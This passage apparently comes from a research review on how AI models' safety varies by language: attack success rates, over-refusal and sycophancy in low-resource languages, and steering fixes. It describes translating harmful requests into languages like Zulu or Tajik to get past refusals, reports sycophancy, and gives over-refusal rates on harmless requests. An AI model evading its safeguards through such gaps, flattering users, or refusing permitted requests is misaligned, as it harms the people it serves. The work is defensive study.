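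Welo Data (2025) ran a much wider test, sending ten leading models a total of 210,000 requests in 79 languages, or about 266 per model in each language. It reported that safety was strongest in English and declined across models in low-resource languages. Welo Data sells multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though academic studies mostly agree with it.

More recent models vary a great deal in how much less safe they are outside English. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested eight open models in 60 languages, using many versions of 200 harmful requests, and measured attack success, the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B had an attack success rate of 0.3% in English and an average of 0.4% in the other languages. Its highest rate was 1.2%, in Zulu, and it refused 3.5% of the matched harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B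 was nearly as hard to misuse, but it refused 31.8% of the harmless requests. Olmo-3.1-32B's attack success rate rose from 0.2% in English to an average of 13.7% in the other languages.

Averages over so many languages can hide high attack success rates in the ones with the least text. For Apertus-v1.5-8B, a Swiss model, the rate averaged 1.9% outside English but was 15.5% in Yoruba, 11.1% in Hausa and 9.0% in Zulu. The paper describes Llama-3.3-70B as most vulnerable in English, where the rate was 8.0% against an average of 5.3% elsewhere, but its figures for single languages include higher rates in Yoruba (16.0%), Nepali (15.7%) and Japanese (14.5%).

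These results show that a developer can now release an open model with almost no gap across 60 languages. We can't tell from them how Alibaba did it, since the company hasn't published Qwen's training data.

### Agreeing with the user

Refusal is only one part of safety training. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, looked at sycophancy, the tendency to endorse whatever the user believes. They gave six open models two ready-made replies to each prompt, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated how probable the model found each of them:

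S = (log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(t_N)) / N.

Here t₁ to t_N are the tokens of the reply, and each probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply scores higher. The model writes nothing, so its poor grammar in a language can't affect the result.

In a test of six models across 38 languages, all six were more sycophantic in five "zero-shot" languages, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in high-resource ones. The gap ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, an Indian model. There were exceptions to this pattern in a middle group of languages, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Gemma 3 was only 0.8 points more sycophantic in that group than in high-resource languages, and Sarvam-M was 1.0 point less sycophantic. Shah and colleagues attribute these exceptions to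 training aimed at the middle group.

They also say that their method isolates safety from fluency, which goes too far because a model must still read the language, even though it doesn't have to write it. A model that understood no Lao would presumably prefer the agreeing reply about half the time, so incomprehension would also produce a rise towards 50%. Some models did pass 70% on safety-critical topics, which random choice can't explain, although a preference for some common phrase in the agreeing replies might. The gap was also nearly the same whatever the subject. For Qwen 2.5 it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones, which suggests that the model understood the language less well in general.

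### Models that were least safe in English

The main evidence that refusal does not simply fall with a language's digital status comes from a Stanford study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 61 configurations of closed models from five families in ten languages, and collected ten replies to every request. English was the least safe language for 22 of the configurations.

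The 61 configurations come from 16 models, because the study ran models at up to four settings of temperature and related controls, which determine how random the replies are. The 22 are all 16 configurations of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. At four settings per model, this would be four Grok models, one DeepSeek model and one or two Claude models. Six or seven of 16 models is still a substantial share, but most of them come from xAI.

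Grok's reversal is large. Across all its configurations, it gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In the configurations without extended reasoning, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Even the Bengali rates are high compared with those of the GPT configurations, which all averaged under 7% across the ten languages. A possible explanation is that xAI chose to train Grok to refuse less and that this choice affected English most. DeepSeek's reversal is probably small in absolute terms, since its overall rate was only about 3%.

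Zhang, Patel and colleagues repeated the test on a second set of requests and again found 22 reversed configurations, this time out of 53. They take this as a sign that the first result wasn't specific to Grok. But in the second list, eight GPT configurations replaced eight Grok ones, so whether a model looks least safe in English seems to depend partly on which requests it gets.

The study also provides little evidence about very small languages. The least resourced of its ten languages, Swahili and Javanese, each have tens of thousands of Wikipedia articles. A reversal in Bengali shows that less text doesn't have to mean less safety, at least where the model knows the language reasonably well, but we can't infer from it how Grok would behave in Tajik.

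### Confusion that looks like compliance

*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) shows how much unclear replies can inflate a gap in refusal rates between languages. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, gave four open models 100 harmful requests in English and in checked Somali translations, then 50 harmless Somali requests to test whether the models could use the language at all.

| Model | English: refused | Somali: refused | Somali: answered | Somali: unclear | Harmless Somali: helpful |
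|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 32 |

Llama's refusal rate differs by 93 percentage points between English and Somali, but its rate of harmful answers differs by 12 points, and the Somali answers were mostly poor. Dahir reread the 30 Somali replies that counted as answers and found nine that were coherent passages of Somali, all from Gemma. Aya answered fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English, where it answered 17%.

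Other tests of Llama-3.1-8B support this reading. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) checked the model's replies for unsafe content and found it in none of 75 English replies and in 35 of 375 replies (9.3%) across five other languages. In Swahili the rate was 10.7%, whereas in the test by Aziz and colleagues the same model failed to refuse 61.4% of Swahili requests. The two tests used different requests, so we can't simply subtract one figure from the other, but confusion probably accounts for much of the 61.4%.

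A model can also appear safe when it is only confused. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) began with a model that had no extra training in Hausa. The model refused all 500 harmful Hausa requests, but an AI judge rated 96.2% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless requests.

Larger models have less of this problem. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* examined replies to harmful requests and found that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters refused 65.5% of the time in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole. Two models with 27 to 31 billion parameters refused in over 96% of replies, and none of their replies was a deflection about the language. Confusion can't explain much of Grok's result either. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its replies,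 and correcting for them changed its rates by less than one percentage point.

### Translation, judges and selection

Bad translation could distort results in either direction. A garbled request may no longer be harmful, so answering it isn't a failure, or it may lose the familiar words that would have led to a refusal. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a request became in a particular language, though a few severe mistranslations produced extreme results. The Somali gaps also appeared with translations checked by a native speaker, so poor translation can't fully explain them.

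Checks on translation are weakest for the languages that need them most, though. Safety experts rated the requests in *How I Aligned Your Model* 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness, but they covered only Chinese and ten European languages. Ivanova reviewed the Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik translations using fluent Russian and some background in Turkish and Farsi, which is more care than most studies take but not the same as asking native speakers.

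In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. A program identified refusals by searching for English phrases, so, as Faruna concedes, it would count a refusal in ordinary Yoruba as compliance. The English requests were also direct, while the others came in a cultural or fictional setting, so the test changed both the language and the framing.

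The ranking of the four languages is weak too. Each had only 14 requests, and the difference between Yoruba and Igala comes to about three of them. Faruna defines the loss of refusal in a language as

loss = 1 − (refusal rate in the language) / (refusal rate in English).

For Igala, this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The paper reports 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates, and its figures for the other three languages have the same discrepancy. The direction of the results may still be correct, but they are among the least reliable measurements here.

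*KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) had a similar problem with GPT-4o in Kazakh. A keyword detector covering Kazakh, Russian and English found refusals in 28.2% of replies. The rate was 5.5% for prompts on family matters, but many of those came from young people asking for help, and a good model shouldn't turn them away.

AI judges do better than keyword searches, and not all of their errors widen the measured gap between languages. The judge that Aziz and colleagues used tended to label replies as refusals, so the true refusal rates may be lower than the published ones. The gap can look modest when people make the final decision. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human annotators overruled the AI judge wherever they disagreed with it, and found that safeguards in other languages tended to lag slightly behind English.

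The selection of test requests is a less obvious source of error. Some tests use only requests that a model refused in English and measure how many it answers in another language. Faruna counts a "loophole" in this way. This sets the English failure rate to zero, so any failure in another language looks like a multilingual gap. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests at random in every language. It will still answer about 10% of the requests it refused in English when they are asked in Hausa, although it treats the two languages identically. The same procedure could make even Grok look safer in English than in Bengali.

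A fair test has to count both the requests a model refuses only in English and those it refuses only in the other language. Dahir counted both and found that Llama refused 93 requests only in English and none only in Somali, a result that selection can't produce.

These errors explain much of the most dramatic figures, especially those for small models that have little ability in the language, but a gap remains. Gemma-2-9B refused every English request and wrote coherent harmful replies in Somali, and the success rate of attacks on Olmo rose from near zero to over 13% in a test that counted only unsafe answers. The size of the gap may also depend on the test format. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study by Marx and Dunaiski that found a significant effect of language on harmful output in multi-turn conversations but not in single requests.

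### Tajik and Persian

Tajik differs from Iranian Persian mainly in script, which makes the pair a natural test of whether script affects refusal. Nobody seems to have tested both on the same model, so the comparison has to be indirect.

The closest available comparison between Persian and Tajik is within the Qwen2.5 family. Ivanova reports that the 14-billion-parameter version refused only 8% of harmful requests in Tajik. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version in English and 11 other languages, including Persian. It found that refusal of unsafe requests was largely stable across them, but over-refusal rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the others. The larger model is unlikely to do far worse than the smaller one in Persian, so Qwen2.5's refusal rate for harmful requests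 is probably much higher in Persian than in Tajik.

For other models, we have results in Persian but not in Tajik. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.5 in English and 4.9 in Persian on a measure of how much its answers would help with a harmful task. It scored 8.0 in Turkish, which has plenty of text online. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, attack success in Persian was 0.1% for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, 5.1% for Llama-3.3-70B, 14.8% for Olmo and 15.6% for Apertus-70B. Models differ so much in Persian alone that we could learn very little by comparing one model's results in Tajik with another's in Persian.

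If the gap within Qwen2.5 is real, the alphabet could explain it. Qwen's training data includes a lot of Persian in Arabic letters and a lot of Russian in Cyrillic, but a Tajik word in Cyrillic looks like neither. *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) notes that Tajik also uses six letters that Russian lacks, and that open models rarely list Tajik among their supported languages. Belarusian is also written in Cyrillic and did far better, so Cyrillic isn't a problem in itself. But Belarusian shares its alphabet with a large relative, Russian, while Tajik is written in a different alphabet from Persian.

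The smaller amount of Tajik text could explain the gap just as well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by transliterating the same Tajik requests into Arabic script and checking whether refusal recovers. If it did, the model would already have had the relevant training but failed to recognise the words. Otherwise, Tajik would more likely need its own training text.

### What happens within Kornai's classes

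Kornai's classes allow a rougher test. The table gives the attack success rates from *How I Aligned Your Model* for six of his clear examples and four of the models.

| Language | Kornai's class | Olmo-3.1-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-4-31B | Apertus-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Thriving | 0.2% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Japanese | Thriving | 9.7% | 14.5% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| Finnish | Thriving | 16.6% | 8.8% | 5.0% | 16.9% |
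| Slovak | Vital | 16.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 16.6% |
| Belarusian | Vital | 19.2% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Hausa | Vital | 21.8% | 11.0% | 5.8% | 9.6% |

Only Olmo comes close to the pattern that digital status would predict, though it does slightly better in Slovak than in Finnish. Llama is safer in Slovak and Belarusian than in Japanese, Finnish or English. Of all 60 languages, Apertus-70B did worst in Hungarian, at 24.0%, although Simons and colleagues place Hungarian at the top level in their count of digital support. Its rate in Zulu was 7.1%, one of the lowest.

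Apertus may do well in Zulu because it can't write much that would be useful to an attacker, in which case the result would again reflect confusion rather than safety. Confusion can't explain the Hungarian result, since Hungarian has plenty of text and should be among the safer languages. So thriving status doesn't guarantee good safety coverage, and results vary widely among languages in the vital class.

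Kornai's main claim was about languages with little or no digital presence, and the tests cover few of these. Even Welo Data's 79 languages are only about 1% of the world's 7,000. Most researchers make their test sets with machine translation, so they can test only the languages that a translation system supports. That would exclude Kornai's examples of "still" languages, which had left no digital trace in his sources.

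A few tests include languages near the bottom of the scale of digital status. *The Language Barrier* included Kamba, a Kenyan language, but a Meta translation model already covered it. Hmong has also been tested, but Google could already translate into it in 2023. Igala is probably the closest to a digitally still language in this research, and Faruna had to write the requests by hand to include it. It may well have been digitally still in 2013, but its two million speakers make it far larger than most languages in that class.

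None of these studies gives a reliable refusal rate for a digitally still language. The measured trend runs from the best-supported languages down to ones such as Tajik, Bashkir and Yoruba, all of which have a Wikipedia and some active writers. Extending it to Kornai's 8,000 dead languages means extrapolating from the few percent of languages with the strongest digital presence.

### Why the risk may peak in the middle

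There is reason to think the gradient would bend if the tests went further down. A harmful reply requires the model both to go ahead and to know the language well enough to be of use:

risk = (chance of not refusing) × (chance of a useful answer if it doesn't refuse).

As a language's resources shrink, models tend to refuse less often, but a smaller share of the replies that aren't refusals engage with the request. In the 2023 results, when GPT-4 didn't refuse, it engaged with the request 79% of the time in Scottish Gaelic, 64% in Zulu, 30% in Hmong and 20% in Guarani. It refused least often in Hmong but gave harmful answers most often in Zulu.

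The example below uses Ivanova's compliance rates for Qwen2.5-14B, which include unclear replies, as the chance of not refusing. The chances of a useful answer are assumptions, since nobody measured them for this model. In one set, the model's ability declines gently as resources shrink, and in the other it declines steeply. Both figures for the digitally still language are also assumptions.

| Language | Not refused | Useful, gentle decline (assumed) | Risk | Useful, steep decline (assumed) | Risk |
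|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 95% | 4.7% | 95% | 4.7% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 85% | 21.0% | 70% | 17.3% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 60% | 36.9% | 20% | 12.3% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 55% | 48.3% | 10% | 8.8% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 55% | 50.6% | 10% | 9.2% |
| A still language | 100% (assumed) | 1% | 1.0% | 1% | 1.0% |

The risk peaks in Tajik if the model's ability declines gently and in Belarusian if it declines steeply. In both cases, the peak is in a language with some digital life. The still language is safer than English in both cases, but only as long as the model is useless in that language. The formula leaves out the harm to speakers who get no help or who act on a garbled answer to an innocent question.

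The Somali results allow a rough check with measured competence. Gemma-2-9B failed to refuse 40% of harmful requests and was helpful on 32% of harmless ones. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted risk of 12.8%. Dahir counted 10% of the harmful requests as answered, nearly all of them coherently. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 93% of harmful requests but was helpful on only 2% of harmless ones, for a predicted risk of 1.9%. Strictly applied, the scoring rules count 12% as answered, but none of those answers was a coherent passage of Somali. Gemma refused far more often than the other three models but was the only one to produce fluent harmful text.

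A model can therefore become more dangerous in a language as it gets better at that language. If its chance of giving a useful answer doubles, its chance of not refusing has to halve to keep the risk the same. In the example, moving Bashkir from the steep assumption to the gentle one raises the risk from 8.8% to 48.3%, with no change in how often the model refuses. Developers could cause a similar increase by adding pre-training text in a small language without extending refusal training to it.

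## Whether models miss the harm or see it and answer anyway

A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so refusal rates don't show which failure occurred.

If a model can't recognize harm in Khmer, developers have to use Khmer text to teach it, so languages with little text will continue to have little safety coverage, as people who hold the loop position expect. If the model recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse, developers could get most of what they need from English and other large languages.

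### Two "curses" in GPT-4 and Llama 2

An early attempt to find the cause, *The Language Barrier*, worked mostly from replies. It sorted GPT-4's replies to harmful requests into harmful ones, harmless ones (which recognised the request and declined) and irrelevant ones, and calculated two rates:

harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all replies.

GPT-4's harmful rate was between 0% and 2% in nine high-resource languages and between 25% and 38% in nine low-resource ones, a gap the paper calls the "harmfulness curse". Its instruction-following rate was at least 98% in the high-resource languages and between 65% and 82% in the low-resource ones, which the paper calls the "relevance curse". Irrelevant replies don't count toward the harmful rate, so GPT-4's failures to follow prompts could not have inflated it directly.

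The researchers then took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with no safety training and trained it on one set of safety examples, machine-translated into high- and low-resource languages in equal amounts. The table shows the harmful rate after each kind of training and for Meta's own safety-trained version.

| Training | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
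| Example replies | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages. The gap appeared during safety training, even when both groups got the same examples.

The paper's abstract traces the problem to pre-training, where the model had seen too little text in these languages. The body says only that the harmfulness curse "possibly" originates there. The one direct test gives the idea little support. The researchers repeated the training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further multilingual pre-training, and the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

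Bad translation could also explain some of the gap, since a model can't learn much from examples that a translation program has garbled. The low-resource figures are based on few replies. Before training, about three quarters of Llama 2's replies in those languages were irrelevant and were not counted.

### Finding harm in a model's activations

Later studies examined models' activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token of a request at each layer. Qwen2.5-7B uses 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, so we can think of a request as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. If harmful requests tend to lie in one region and harmless requests in another, the direction from the harmless region to the harmful one is the harmfulness direction.

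Aziz and colleagues calculated it as a difference of means. They averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to a length of 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / |μ_harmful − μ_harmless|.

A request's harmfulness score is its position along this direction, calculated by multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding the results.

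Here is an invented example with two activations instead of 3,584.

| Request | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 3) | 5.8 |
| English, harmful | (7, 5) | 8.6 |
| English, harmless | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| English, harmless | (3, 2) | 3.6 |
| Khmer, harmful | (4, 2) | 4.4 |
| Khmer, harmful | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| Khmer, harmless | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| Khmer, harmless | (2, 0) | 1.6 |

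The English harmful requests average (6, 4) and the harmless ones (2, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). The first request scores 5 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6, or 5.8.

Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 4.7. It then handles all four English requests correctly but answers both harmful requests in Khmer. Those two still score higher than the harmless Khmer requests, so the model has the information to tell them apart, but the Khmer scores have shifted downward. A threshold of 2.3 would work perfectly for Khmer but would also make the model refuse the harmless English request that scores 3.6, so each language needs its own threshold.

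Researchers measure the separation without choosing a threshold by using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 if the scores are uninformative and 1 if the separation is perfect. In the Khmer example it is 1, even though the English threshold flags none of the harmful requests.

Aziz and colleagues took a direction from ten high-resource languages and tested how well it separated harmful from harmless requests in 23 languages on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC was mostly above 0.85 and far above chance even in the weakest cases, including several where the model rarely refused. The direction came entirely from other languages, so a model that represented harmful and harmless Khmer requests the same way could not have produced such scores. Because the models often separated the two kinds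 of request even where they failed to refuse, Aziz and colleagues consider it incomplete to blame weak refusal outside English on poor separation, as Wang and colleagues had done.

A high AUC shows that an outside observer can read the information, but the model itself might not use it. So Aziz and colleagues also added the direction to the models' activations during generation. Refusal of harmful requests rose in the low-resource languages, but it peaked at a larger addition than in high-resource languages. We would expect this if the scores had shifted downward.

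### Recalibrating with 32 examples

If the main problem is a shifted threshold, a handful of examples in the language should be enough to correct it. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages, using ten related directions instead of one. They then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language and reset the threshold. When the classifier labels a request harmful, the method adds the harmfulness direction while the model writes, to push it towards refusing. Another adjustment limits over-refusal on requests labelled harmless. The model's weights don't change, and its scores on a general knowledge test barely moved.

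The table gives averages over the three models and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). CAST and AdaSteer are earlier activation-steering methods that Aziz and colleagues adapted to use the same examples.

| Method | Harmful: refused | Harmless: refused | Refusal selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Aziz and colleagues | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
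| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

Neither rival improved on the unrepaired models, so the comparison with no repair is more informative. Repair gained about 20 points, which is large for 64 examples, but the repaired models still failed to refuse a third of the harmful requests.

The three models responded quite differently. The last two columns split the remaining failures into those where the classifier missed the harm and those where it detected it but the model still didn't refuse.

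| Model | Selectivity, no repair | High-resource data only | With 32 examples per class | Failures: harm missed | Failures: harm caught, no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Gemma | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Qwen and Gemma made most of their gains before the classifier had any examples in the target language, which is close to what the transfer position predicts. Until those examples were added, Llama did worse than it had with no repair.

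Gemma nearly always refused once the classifier had detected harm, so a better classifier would fix most of its remaining failures, but not most of Qwen's. In Amharic, the classifier detected harm in 83.6% of the harmful requests given to Qwen, but 52.1% of all the harmful requests were detected and still not refused. The study counted only refusals, so some of these replies may have been confused rather than harmful.

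Examples from one small language can also help with another. For Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one of the six languages did almost as well on the other five. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed harm and false alarms, was 0.912 in the original language and 0.908 in the others. For Llama, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

The repair also worked on local harms, where transfer should be difficult. Aziz and colleagues tested it on IndoSafety, a set of requests that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Gemma's refusal rate rose from 14.9% to 88.7%, Qwen's from 6.0% to 68.1% and Llama's from 16.2% to 60.4%. Among 1,316 requests about regional sensitivities, the classifiers missed only 2% to 3%. But IndoSafety has no matching harmless requests, so the researchers used everyday instructions for comparison, and a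 classifier that flagged every mention of religion or separatism would have done just as well.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

The same weakness affects the main result. The harmful requests in these studies mostly ask for help with crimes, while the harmless ones are ordinary instructions, such as writing a summary, so they differ in topic, vocabulary and length as well as in harm. Balani and Panda (2026) found in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that length alone distinguished harmful from harmless requests of this kind with an AUC of 0.688.

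Balani and Panda repeated the measurement with XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound like them, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. They trained a classifier on English activations and tested it in nine other languages. The table shows some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Similar-sounding harmless requests |
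|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Performance in Amharic falls almost to chance. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results. In the low-resource languages, both models seem to detect that a request is about a dangerous topic, but they are much worse at detecting whether the request itself is harmful.

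Bad translation is the obvious alternative explanation. Balani and Panda checked for it by translating the requests back into English and comparing the characters with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about equally well, yet AUC fell by 0.208 for Telugu and 0.019 for Vietnamese. This control is helpful but not decisive, because a harmful request often differs from its harmless counterpart by only a word or two. A translation could get that word wrong and still match nearly all the characters.

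Tokenisation may also contribute. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, and languages that needed more tokens generally lost more separation. Hindi is an exception, since it needed about as many tokens as Amharic but lost far less separation. After Balani and Panda controlled for translation quality and token counts, the effect of a language's resources was no longer statistically significant, though nine languages are too few to tell the three effects apart.

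Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) take a similar approach in *Minionese*, a benchmark that pairs each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless twin of the same structure and length. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages and trained a separate classifier for each language, so the signal didn't have to resemble the English one. The AUC was at least 0.85 in the upper three of their four resource tiers, but it came close to chance in the models' later layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

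So models fail in both ways. In Swahili, a third-tier language, the classifiers could detect harm, but Qwen refused only 4% of the harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, there was much less signal to detect, and reconnecting the signal to refusal can't help much if it is missing.

If a model can tell only that an Amharic request sounds dangerous, repairing refusal by making it act on that signal would also lead it to refuse nurses, journalists and worried parents with legitimate questions. The repaired models' 12.7% refusal rate on harmless requests wouldn't reveal this, because it was measured on everyday instructions.

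### Bashkir, Tajik and four African languages

In October 2026, Ivanova took similar measurements for Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. She used a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups of points form tight clusters that are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. The last two columns show how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after she added a direction calculated from English.

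| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

A push from English was almost enough on its own to prevent the failures in Belarusian, and it prevented about half of them in Tajik and Bashkir. That is a large effect, given that the model had hardly ever refused in those two languages. However, Ivanova reports the effect only for harmful requests, and the model may have begun to refuse harmless ones too.

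The low silhouette scores don't necessarily contradict the high AUCs in the June study. Two groups of points can overlap heavily and still be easy to separate along one line. Ivanova had chosen layer 30 for the comparison, but found that the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal around layers 20 to 25. A larger push, or one at a better layer, might therefore achieve more.

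*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* is gloomier. Its prompts are among the best in this research, because native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected the translations and then wrote versions that suited local life. The study took the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in each language and calculated how much of the English difference it retained:

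retained share = (d_language · d_English) / (d_English · d_English).

In the invented example, the English difference is (4, 3) and the Khmer one is (2.5, 1), so Khmer retains 13/25, or 52%. The real models retained under 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Some values were negative, so in those cases harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average.

Negative values are hard to reconcile with AUCs far above chance in Amharic and Swahili. The two studies used different prompts and sometimes different layers, and Ivanova's results suggest that the choice of layer could matter a lot. The June study also derived its direction from ten languages pooled together, which probably made the direction less specific to English.

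The study's main evidence that the models have the relevant concepts is that literal and localised prompts shifted the activations in nearly the same direction. But the researchers measured both shifts from the same set of harmless prompts, in the same language, so the directions would be similar even if the activations reflected only a change of topic. The finding does suggest that localised wording was not the main obstacle. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

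### From recognition to refusal

If a model recognises harm but answers anyway, something must go wrong before it replies. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for where this happens in Sarvam-30B, a larger model built for English and the main Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small sub-networks.

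Kompella and Mahajan calculated harmfulness directions for English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam from pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests. In the middle of the network, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the Indian ones (1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). The sub-networks most associated with harm in English also overlapped considerably with those for the Indian languages in the middle layers, but by the last layer the overlap was no greater than chance. They suggest that this loss of overlap may cause the safety gap. When they strengthened the harm signal throughout the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones.

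This is good evidence that a model larger than the ones in the other studies can recognize a harmful request and still answer it. But Sarvam's developers set out to cover these Indian languages, which may partly explain why the model has a notion of harm shared across them. We can't assume that this notion would extend to a language the developers ignored.

Miao and colleagues traced the connection in more detail. For each language, they looked for neurons that contributed heavily to refusals but not to ordinary replies. They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one altered the other. They call the resulting chains safety pathways. A small part of each language's pathways also appeared in the English ones, and responses were safer to begin with in languages that shared more of their pathways with English.

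They then trained only the parameters that belonged to the English pathways, under 1% of each model, on safety examples in several languages. On the MultiJail benchmark, this reduced Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 28.1% to 8.3%. Training an equally small random set of parameters reduced it only to 26.9%, so the choice of parameters mattered. It mattered less for Llama, where the rate fell from 31.9% to 5.0% with the pathway parameters and to 9.0% with the random set.

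The test most relevant to borrowing left one language out of the training data at a time. Gemma's average attack success rate on MultiJail across the five omitted languages still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. This improvement doesn't seem to have required a related language in the training data. The rate fell from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean, which had no relative there, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali, which is related to Nepali. But none of the five languages is very small, and Gemma was already fairly safe in all of them.

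### Larger models and smaller languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, several of them released in 2024. These experiments require access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't repeat them on the leading closed models. Larger models may be better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in languages such as Amharic. We don't know whether the newer open models with almost no safety gap recognise harm better or refuse more reliably once they recognise it.

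Most of the test requests are also translations from English, with IndoSafety the main exception. The translated requests test whether a model recognises harms that English speakers thought to write down.

The most serious limit is that the models had seen at least some text in all the languages chosen. Even so, *Minionese* found that harmful and harmless requests in Guarani overlapped almost completely. A model trained on 2,000 pages of Dzongkha would probably have even less to learn from. There, 32 examples could adjust a threshold but hardly teach the model what a harmful request is, so the loop position may well be right that coverage has to start with more text. Nobody seems to have tried the repair in a digitally still language.

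## Whether weak safety coverage reinforces itself

The link between scarce text and weak refusal doesn't prove a feedback loop, because a third factor could cause both, as with the link between keyboards and spellcheckers. For example, a wealthy state with a large market produces plenty of text and also gives AI companies a reason to hire annotators there.

Weak safety coverage reinforces itself only if it causes a later loss of users, data or investment, and that loss weakens safety coverage further. Each link in this loop passes on some fraction of a loss, and the product of those fractions is the share that returns to the start. If four links each pass on half of a loss, only about 6% of it returns, and repeated passes around the loop make the original loss about 7% larger in total. If any link passes on almost nothing, the loop has almost no effect, however strong the other links are.

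### A model in which badly served users leave

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes such a loop in services that learn from their own users. Its example is a speech recogniser that often misunderstands people with a minority accent. Those people stop using it, so the company collects fewer recordings of them, and the next version may understand the accent even less.

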